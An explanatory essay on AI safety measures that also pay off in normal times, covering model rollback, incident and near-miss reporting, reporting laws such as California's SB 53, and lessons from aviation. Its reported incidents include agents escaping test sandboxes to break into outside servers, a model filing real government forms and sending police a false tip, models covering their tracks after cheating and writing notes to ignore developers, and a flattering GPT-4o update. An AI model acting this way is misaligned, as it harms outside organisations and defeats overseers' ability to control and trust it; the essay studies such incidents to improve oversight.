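# AI safety measures that pay for themselves in normal times and prepare labs for catastrophe

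## What counts as a dual-purpose safety measure

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, take many precautions against harm from their products. Some pay for themselves in an ordinary year because they catch faulty updates, prevent waste or keep customers. Some of those, such as the ability to switch users back to last week's model, would also limit the damage in a catastrophe.

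OpenAI needed that ability in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), they changed the model's standing instructions late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

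OpenAI could do this because it still had the old model. A trained model consists of its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that a lab can return to, and a rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version. In April 2025, the rollback gave OpenAI a better-behaved product within days. The ability to roll back would matter far more if a lab found that its newest model was helping someone build a weapon.

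So the measure has two kinds of value. Its routine value is what it saves or earns in a year without a catastrophe. Its crisis value is the loss it would avert in a catastrophe, weighted by the chance of one. A dual-purpose safety measure has both. A catastrophe-only measure has only crisis value, so it helps only if a catastrophe happens or nearly happens. ("Dual-use" is a separate term, usually applied to technology with both civilian and military applications.) Besides rollback, the main candidates at frontier labs are incident reporting, records of computing power and staged release of new models.

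California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, provides a workable threshold for "catastrophe". The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, listed in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

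California's definition of a catastrophe requires a "single incident", which excludes many harms. For example, OpenAI worried about the flattering GPT-4o partly because of its possible effects on mental health, but that kind of harm is spread thinly across many users and would probably never count as one incident.

### Two tests

A safety measure is dual-purpose if it passes two tests. It passes the funding test if the lab would fund it even if catastrophe were impossible, and it passes the crisis test if it would still work in a catastrophe. Neither test is specific to AI, and both are easier to understand through more familiar examples.

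| Measure | Funding test: would anyone pay for it if disaster were impossible? | Crisis test: does it work in the disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm | No | Yes |
| Spare hospital beds | In part | Yes, if they are still empty |
| Road tunnel that carries floodwater | In part | Yes |
| Customer-satisfaction dashboard | Yes | No |

A fire alarm is a clear example of a safety measure that helps only in a catastrophe. In a building that could not burn, it would only cost money and produce false alarms.

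Spare hospital beds are only partly dual-purpose. A hospital that never expected an epidemic or a train crash would still pay for some spare beds to cover a bad week in winter. Beyond that number, an empty bed with a nurse assigned to it earns nothing. Everyday use can also take up the crisis capacity it was supposed to fund, because a manager short of money will be tempted to fill the spare beds with routine patients, leaving them unavailable on the day of a crash.

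The road tunnel is a real one in Kuala Lumpur, and it shows how engineers dealt with that conflict. After decades of floods in the city centre, the Malaysian government asked developers in 2001 for a way to get river water past it. One group proposed a tunnel, eventually 9.7 kilometres long, which would have stood empty for most of the year. Darby, an engineer at one of the firms that worked on it, writes in *A Dual-Purpose Tunnel* that the developer was under pressure to make a competitive bid. It considered whether the empty space could also carry traffic, since tolls would reduce the money it needed from the government. The middle 3 kilometres got two road decks. *Dual Purpose Tunnel Becomes a Very Smart Solution* (2005), from the construction trade magazine ENR, calls the road an "afterthought" that subsidises the $525 million project. About 30,000 cars a day use the road, according to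 Road Traffic Technology, an industry website. The table has "in part" because nobody would have bored 9.7 kilometres of tunnel just for a 3-kilometre road.

Sharing the tunnel created a danger that a plain flood tunnel does not have, because the cars must be out before the water comes in. The design Darby describes depends on a forecast of the river's flow.

- Below 70 cubic metres per second, operators divert nothing.
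- Between 70 and 150, which Darby expected about ten times a year, the water runs through a void under the lower road deck and traffic carries on above it.
- Above 150, which Darby expected about once a year, operators close the road, allow 45 minutes to clear it and open the gates to the road decks. Water begins to spill into the tunnel 50 to 60 minutes after the diversion starts.

If the clearing takes too long, a holding pond and the void under the road hold the water while emergency gates keep it off the decks. The plan allows 48 hours to wash and reopen the road.

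The SMART tunnel has worked. Yusop, Alaldin and Zakaria (2020), in *Stormwater Management and Road Tunnel (SMART)*, count 272 diversions between July 2007 and December 2015, five of them during major floods. On 7 March 2012, one rain gauge recorded 227 millimetres in four hours, more than engineers expect there once in a century. The system diverted 3.3 million cubic metres of water, and the river in the city centre rose 15 centimetres above its banks for 27 minutes. Yusop helps run the control centre and so is not a neutral judge, but the figures are specific. The operators also get regular practice, with about 32 diversions a year.

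A customer-satisfaction dashboard is the opposite of the fire alarm. Any lab would pay for one on commercial grounds, but the GPT-4o episode is good evidence that it would fail the crisis test. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users. It now thinks that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had added to the training process as an extra reward, helped cause the flattery. User feedback was of some use after the release, since staff were monitoring it over the weekend when they recognised the problem. It would probably be less useful in a catastrophe of the Californian kind, because someone who had just received expert help with a pathogen would be satisfied with the model.

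### No-regret measures, co-benefits and options

In climate policy, "no regrets" measures are those worth having whatever happens. *No Regrets Options*, part of an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, defines them as ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions whose direct and indirect benefits cover their costs. By convention, those benefits exclude any climate damage that the cuts avoid. The equivalent for a lab is a measure whose routine value alone covers its cost, so it passes the funding test outright.

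No-regret and dual-purpose measures overlap but are not the same. The satisfaction dashboard is a no-regret measure but does nothing in a catastrophe. The Kuala Lumpur tunnel is dual-purpose, but tolls paid for only part of it, so the city would have reason to regret the expense if it never flooded again. The IPCC definition in principle includes costs and benefits to everybody, while the funding test includes only those to the lab, so a measure could be no-regret for society and still lose the lab money.

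A co-benefit is a side benefit of a measure aimed elsewhere. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* (2022) defines it as a positive effect that a policy with one objective has on another objective. The word describes intentions: the road is a co-benefit of a flood tunnel, and if the planners had started with the road, the flood relief would have been the co-benefit. Whether a measure is dual-purpose does not depend on which aim came first. (Disaster economists build side benefits into a broader claim, the triple dividend of resilience.)

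Option-preserving measures make it possible to act later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the research institute LawAI, makes the fullest recent case for them in AI policy. It advises governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and to build the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. The argument has four premises. The first is that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. The fourth is that the capacity for that oversight takes years to build, because agencies have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure channels for testing and information, and obtain flexible legal powers. If governments wait until the risks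 are unmistakable, Winter and Bullock write, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed."

The argument depends mostly on the last premise, because a government that could assemble a competent regulator in a month could safely wait and see.

The essay's list of measures includes reporting and transparency rules, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security for model weights, and hiring. Several would cost companies very little. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule that lapsed after President Trump revoked the underlying order. The essay estimates that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The expense falls on taxpayers, and the essay sets a very low bar for spending their money, arguing that even if the funding for a given policy has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5%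 chance of some improvement in so large a transition justifies it many times over.

This argument is a persuasive reason for governments to spend more than they do now, but it is a weak guide to what they should fund, because a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify almost any measure. Winter and Bullock do rule out measures that would slow innovation, and they leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They also concede that a regulator with new powers may be too eager to use them.

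An option-preserving measure may have no routine value. Winter and Bullock accept that most of what they recommend will turn out to have been redundant if AI progress levels off. They would still call it money well spent, just as a homeowner doesn't regret last year's fire insurance. A dual-purpose measure also has to be useful when there is no emergency. Some measures fit both descriptions. A checkpoint lets labs return to an earlier version of a model, which they already do after ordinary bad updates. An agency that collects incident reports now learns how to handle confidential information before it has to do so in an emergency.

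### When a lab will adopt a measure

A government can at least try to count benefits to the whole country. A lab mostly counts its own, and a simple rule shows the difference this makes. The lab adopts a measure if

R + s × p × A ≥ C

R is the measure's routine value per year and C is its yearly cost. The chance of a catastrophe in a given year is p, and A is the loss the measure would avert if one happened, so the crisis value is p × A. The share of A that the lab itself would bear is s.

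As a hypothetical example, suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and would avert $20 billion of losses in a catastrophe, 10% of which the lab would otherwise bear. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the measure's crisis value is 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million a year. That is twice the cost, so society as a whole should buy the measure for its crisis value alone. The lab's share of that value is only $2 million a year, so its decision depends on R.

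| Routine value (R) | Lab's yearly benefit | Society's yearly benefit | Lab's decision at a cost of $10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2m | $20m | Declines |
| $9m | $11m | $29m | Adopts, but only because of the $2m |
| $12m | $14m | $32m | Adopts, and would have done so anyway |

If the measure has no routine value, the lab turns it down, even though its benefit to society is twice its cost. This can happen even when everyone at the lab is careful and well informed. The lab would adopt the measure if it bore half of the losses instead of a tenth, or if it put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.5% instead of 0.1%. People could easily disagree that much about that chance, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

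The real value of s is hard to estimate, but there are reasons to think it is well below 1. In the shorter web version of their essay, Winter and Bullock grant that labs have strong incentives to avoid a disaster that would ruin their reputations and provoke regulators. But they add that competition leads to underinvestment in safety and that the gravest harms would fall mostly on outsiders. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so the share it bears shrinks as the catastrophe grows. Fines under SB 53 do little to raise that share, because they are capped at $1 million per violation (Tjan, 2025, *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers*), or 0.005% of the $20 billion in the example.

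The rule is crude because it assumes that the lab is a single, careful decision-maker that knows R and p and is indifferent to risk, and it ignores managers who care about the public for its own sake. The rule applies afresh every year. If the routine value of the measure in the last row fell from $12 million to $7 million, perhaps because a cheaper tool now did the everyday part of the job, the lab's benefit would drop to $9 million and it would stop paying for the measure, even though the crisis value would still be $20 million.

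### Additionality

In the table row where R is $12 million, society gets its protection without anyone having to argue for the measure, so arguing for it would achieve nothing. Additionality is whether an argument causes a lab to adopt a measure that it would not have adopted anyway. The term comes from climate policy. In the IPCC glossary, a cut in emissions is additional if it would not have occurred without the policy or activity in question. Buyers of carbon offsets need to know whether a cut is additional because a landowner can sell credits for a forest that nobody was going to cut down.

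In the example, the risk of catastrophe changes the lab's decision only when R is between $8 million and $10 million. Below $8 million, the lab declines the measure even after counting its share of the crisis value. At $10 million or more, it adopts the measure even without counting that share. The $2 million width of this range equals s × p × A, the lab's own stake in the catastrophe. When that stake is small, a lab's worry about its own losses changes its decision on few measures.

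An argument from everyday benefits, by contrast, is additional only if the lab has underestimated those benefits. Suppose that R is really $9 million, but the lab has never added up what bad updates cost it and assumes that R is zero. It sees a benefit of $2 million and declines. If someone shows it the $9 million, it adopts the measure. The argument would also be additional if R were $12 million and the lab had overlooked it, but it would not be additional at either figure if the lab already knew R.

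If a safety measure pays for itself, we need to explain why labs haven't already adopted it. Climate economists have debated the same question about emission cuts, and the IPCC traces their disagreement to different starting assumptions. Analysts who study actual practice in particular industries usually assume that firms are not fully efficient, and they find cuts that would save money overall. Analysts who model the economy from the top down assume that it is already efficient, so in their models every cut costs money. According to the IPCC, free gains can exist only where there is a flaw such as missing information, distorted prices, weak competition or poor regulation, and they go unrealized until someone corrects it. At a lab, the flaw might be as simple as a safety team paying for the checkpoints while the product team gets the savings.

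## Reporting incidents and near misses

A lab can't tell whether a safety measure would pay for itself unless it has added up what its bad updates cost. Incident reports, in which staff record what went wrong, how serious it was and why, can supply those figures. The same routine would alert the people who could stop a dangerous failure.

### What counts as an incident

As of July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That paper uses a definition based on effects, in which an incident is any event that caused harm or could have. A near miss is then an incident that didn't cause harm.

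The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) instead uses a definition based on control. NIST produced this voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It applies mainly to organisations that train or test AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer with little supervision.

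The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and may be meant to define the task or to keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the lab. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

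This excludes many model failures. The flattering version of GPT-4o would not count, because no agent broke a limit. An agent that leaks files because an attacker hid instructions in a web page it read would not count either, because the agencies treat such actions as instructed.

The guidance also distinguishes control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, a much older category in federal law. A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a computer system or the information on it, while a control incident is defined by its source, which is an AI system, so an event can be both.

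| Event | AI system is the source | Computer system or data is the target |
|---|---|---|
| A person steals model weights | No | Yes |
| An agent under test breaks into another company's server | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes an unauthorised payment from an account it is allowed to use | Yes | No |
| An agent leaks files on an attacker's hidden instructions | No | Yes |

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. Anthropic had given the model a practice copy of a government form to fill in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said that the department had processed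 none of them and that its systems were never compromised (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

Most of the definition fits easily, because nobody told the model to use the live site and the practice copy implicitly limited the task. It is less clear whether the action was "significant". Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its models' earlier break-ins at outside organisations. The White House's AI task force referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". In the agencies' definition, "significant" describes the action rather than its consequences, and sending an official form to a government is a significant act even if a clerk later discards it. The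 case is therefore most naturally read as a control incident of low severity. Under the effects-based definition, the same 20 applications would probably be a near miss, so anyone comparing incident counts from two databases should check which definition each one uses.

It is harder to say whether the State Department's website was a target. Hoefer thinks this was not a conventional intrusion, and the form was open to the public. But the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers violations of law and of acceptable-use policies, so 20 bogus applications might qualify. Distinguishing the source from the target is useful here mainly because it shows where the evidence was. Security staff at the State Department could have searched for a compromised system and found nothing wrong. The explanation was in Anthropic's records, so only Anthropic was well placed to report what had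 happened.

### From noticing to telling others

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides incident handling into three stages, and the federal guidance divides it into five. Dividing it into seven makes it easier to see who benefits from each step.

| Step | In an ordinary week | In a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Catches agents that cheat before the lab trains on their results | Gives hours or days of warning |
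| Log | Shows that small faults in different teams have a common pattern | Lets staff search quickly for other cases |
| Grade severity | Keeps minor faults from taking up the emergency team's time | Gets the right people out of bed |
| Preserve evidence | Lets engineers reproduce a bug | Shows what an agent did, even if it hid its tracks |
| Find the cause | Replaces several patches with one repair | Tells the lab whether to stop one test or every copy of a model |
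| Fix | Keeps the same fault from interrupting work again | Prevents a second disaster when work resumes |
| Tell others | Lets an affected organisation close a hole | Lets governments respond and other labs check their own models |

Incidents can be hard to notice because the person who sees something odd may not know what it means. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent posting on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later wrote that the leaders who handled the response had not known about the message board. Yet the company had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, that it had escalation thresholds and on-call rotations.

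Missed warnings can be expensive even without a break-in. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also used an internal software repository to swap requests and answers between training samples that should have been separate. A lab that trains on copied answers pays for the computing time and may get a model that is better at copying.

Anthropic was able to trace break-ins from its security tests only because it had kept the transcripts, which are records of what a model read and did. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins at outside organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access.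 Staff found the gap in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and discovered a fourth break-in dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as severe. A reliable list of which tests had internet access would probably have made much of this work unnecessary, and in a catastrophe a lab would not have a month to search.

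Labs have no common scale for severity, and the federal agencies list one as future work. This matters because who is told about an event depends on how severely it is graded. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it affected another company. It treated a separate episode, in which its agents ran a message board on a German wiki, more like a research finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the two differ, but also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before the public did. A lab that grades events only by the harm they have already done will give almost every near miss its lowest grade.

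Labs need to protect evidence from their AI agents. Fried and Sabin report that some OpenAI models left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating. One unreleased model used summaries to keep track of its work, and OpenAI found 27 in which it had written directions to ignore developers' messages. The federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs because an agent that can edit a log can make it unreliable as evidence.

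Investigators then have to find the cause in those records. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Correcting that error removes a cause common to all four cases. OpenAI's incidents are harder to explain. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, blamed both weak security controls and models that improved faster than the company had expected. A lab can correct a network setting in one place, but a bad habit learned in training is present in every copy of the model. The federal guidance therefore calls for labs to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work.

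Labs have performed worst at telling others about incidents. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month before notifying the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google's model Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside lab ran, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

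Yet disclosure can do a lot of good. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after OpenAI's breach became public, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had discovered or disclosed. This is probably the best evidence so far that one lab's report improves safety at another. But the benefit went to other labs and to the organisations their agents might have attacked next, while OpenAI got the bad publicity. Under the adoption rule, the six internal steps add to a lab's own routine value, R, whereas telling others mostly adds to its costs.

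### What companies tell investors

If companies lose more than they gain by telling others about incidents, we would expect them to disclose little unless a specific duty requires it. Securities filings offer a way to check this. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports. Of 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to companies listed in the United States. They read the annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events that each company filed in the 12 months after the incident.

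| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A legal consequence, without identifying the incident | 3 |
| General language about a related AI risk | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The seven substantive disclosures mostly followed a large financial loss or a formal legal process. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million at Cruise, its driverless-car business. Seven disclosures were too few to establish whether companies were more open about more severe incidents.

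These figures do not show that companies broke the law. A listed company has to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one faulty chatbot answer rarely matters to Alphabet's value. US law also did not specifically require companies to report AI incidents to investors during the period. The sample is narrow, since Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents and the study excluded private companies, which at the time included Anthropic. But even without the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining cases had no substantive disclosure.

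*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a larger study, used a looser test. It matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings by type of risk, so a general warning could count as a match. Even so, 42% of incidents had no match when the researchers used seven broad types of risk, and 26% would have had none even if any mention of an AI harm had counted. Investors can learn from filings that AI is risky, but they will seldom learn what happened in a particular incident.

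### Thresholds and deadlines

Governments have started to write reporting rules specifically for AI, and OpenAI has written one for itself.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
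| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU code of practice | A "serious incident" | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's models | "Immediately" | The federal government and those affected |
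| OpenAI's voluntary process | Model misalignment | 6 business days if ready to disclose, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases | The public |

California's reporting form is short. According to the text of SB 53 in the legal database Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports through a confidential portal, described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary with the names removed.

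The emergency office may have little to summarise. Many people expected SB 53 to apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

The definition explains why. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

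- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if it leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage);
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

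OpenAI's agents clearly escaped its control, but they injured nobody, and OpenAI described access to limited private data, not damage near a billion dollars. The deception clause is the most open to argument. To rely on it, the state would have had to find both that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe.

A reporting duty with such a high threshold does little outside a catastrophe. California's emergency office might receive its first serious report in the middle of a disaster, whereas the operators of Kuala Lumpur's flood tunnel get about 32 chances a year to practise. New York and Illinois will have the same problem, with a shorter deadline for reports. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the reporting threshold in any of the three states.

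State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and OpenAI both now want a stronger law. Wiener says Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

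The EU's threshold is lower but less certain. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may not have had to report it, because the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and the breach arguably caused none of them. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI has also signed the code of practice, which has a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches.

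The White House task force said in October that notification was "not optional". It did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. It has since put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process.

OpenAI's process has the lowest threshold in the table. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) commits the company to disclosing cases in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended, and OpenAI has already published cases that harmed nobody. Any employee can flag a case and, if managers decide against disclosing it, take it to senior leadership. But one reporting track has no fixed deadline, and it is generally for complex cases involving third parties, which are the ones outsiders most need to know about. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder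 of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding existing laws would be a more durable solution.

Shorter deadlines would help less than they seem to, because the legal deadlines start only when a company discovers or becomes aware of an incident. In July 2026 another of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a roughly two-month delay. Even a 24-hour deadline would have shortened that by at most a couple of weeks, because most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic had noticed the tip.

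### The aviation model

People who design reporting systems for AI often look to aviation. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for a system like those long used in healthcare and transport. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of a crash that a report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

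The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file reports. NASA removes identifying details and returns a dated receipt to the sender.

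Two protections encourage people to use the system. First, the FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who can produce the receipt for a report filed within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or pilots with another violation in the past five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record, and an injured passenger can still sue the airline.

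The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can correct them and publishes the anonymised reports in a searchable database.

The evidence that this reporting system saves lives is weaker than its reputation suggests. Fatal airline accidents in the United States have become much rarer since the 1970s, but many other things improved over the same period. After the Dulles crash, for instance, the FAA also required airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots of approaching ground, to prevent that kind of accident. The number of reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because a rise may mean either more danger or more willingness to report. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields in which incentives and confidential channels strongly affect how many incidents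 people record. Aviation is good evidence that protecting people who report produces more reports, and that reports expose particular hazards such as a confusing chart, but it doesn't show how many crashes those reports prevented.

Aviation's system also relies on individuals, since often only the crew knows about a mistake in the cockpit. An AI agent usually leaves a transcript, so a lab depends less on people reporting their own mistakes and more on someone reading the transcripts. But a lab still sometimes needs individuals to report what they see, such as a researcher who notices a strange message board. The closest equivalent to aviation's system for such reports is OpenAI's rule that any employee can flag a case.

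### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

The main objection to candid reporting is that it helps people sue. A good report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when. As Hoefer notes, those details are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise writing down as little as possible.

Labs that disclose incidents do risk being sued. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to it, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports. By then OpenAI had published a technical report and let outside investigators examine the incident, which gave a plaintiff plenty of material to use. But silence might not have protected OpenAI either, because the victim of an incident may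 well find out about it. Hugging Face had announced the break-in days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to KQED, a public broadcaster.

The objection is stronger for near misses. If an agent almost escapes and an engineer stops it, nobody outside the lab needs to know, and the lab loses nothing by keeping quiet. But a written report could later help prove that the lab knew about a weakness and didn't fix it. Lawyers therefore have the most reason to discourage the reports that give the earliest warning.

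SB 53 deals with only part of this problem. Its exemption from public-records requests keeps reports away from journalists and competitors, but the attorney general, who may share them with other parts of government, also enforces the law. Pilots objected to much the same arrangement in 1975.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. These would give legal protection to companies that report promptly and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already suggested protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

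A serious drawback of a broad safe harbour is that it would weaken labs' reason to prevent incidents. A lab that could escape liability by filing a report would bear a smaller share of the harm it causes, the s in the adoption rule. Victims might also lose their compensation. A narrower version, closer to aviation's, would stop regulators and plaintiffs from using a near-miss report as evidence but leave victims free to sue over actual harm. It seems better to try the narrower version first, since it protects the reports that labs have most reason not to write.

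GovAI's other recommendations would close gaps that the incidents of 2026 exposed. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation, which the EU does not currently require. Developers would have to keep specified data, make plans to fix failures and submit to checks that they had carried out those plans. The lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, which could have helped the State Department when it received the visa applications.

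Labs already have reasons to keep good records and fix faults, so rules requiring this would mostly make existing practice more reliable. They have much less reason to invite an independent investigation or report near misses to a government, so a legal duty to do either would change their behaviour more. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also favours mandatory reports to an independent body, as part of a scheme that accepts voluntary ones too.

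A duty to report near misses would need a sensible cut-off. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts merely for signs of internet access. If one in a thousand of those had counted as a near miss, California's emergency office would have received 9,200 reports from one company.

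## Rolling back or withdrawing a model

An incident report does little good unless someone can then take the model away from its users. A lab can roll the model back to an earlier version or withdraw it, which means ending access whether or not anything replaces it. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 because an update had made the product worse. Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June 2026 because of a government order.

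*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) made an early case for preparing such measures. It argued that tests before release will miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model, and that labs should therefore be ready to restrict a model after release. The options range from blocking particular users, to limiting how often and for what purposes people may use the model, to shutting it down. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for example, the lab might keep it running only for a short list of safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), treats these corrections as one layer of a wider defence, which also needs continuous logging and thresholds for action.

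### What a rollback requires

To be able to roll back a model, a lab has to save the old checkpoint and matching versions of the system prompt and software that made it a working product. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the lab places before every conversation. The software stores earlier work, filters answers and connects the model to other tools.

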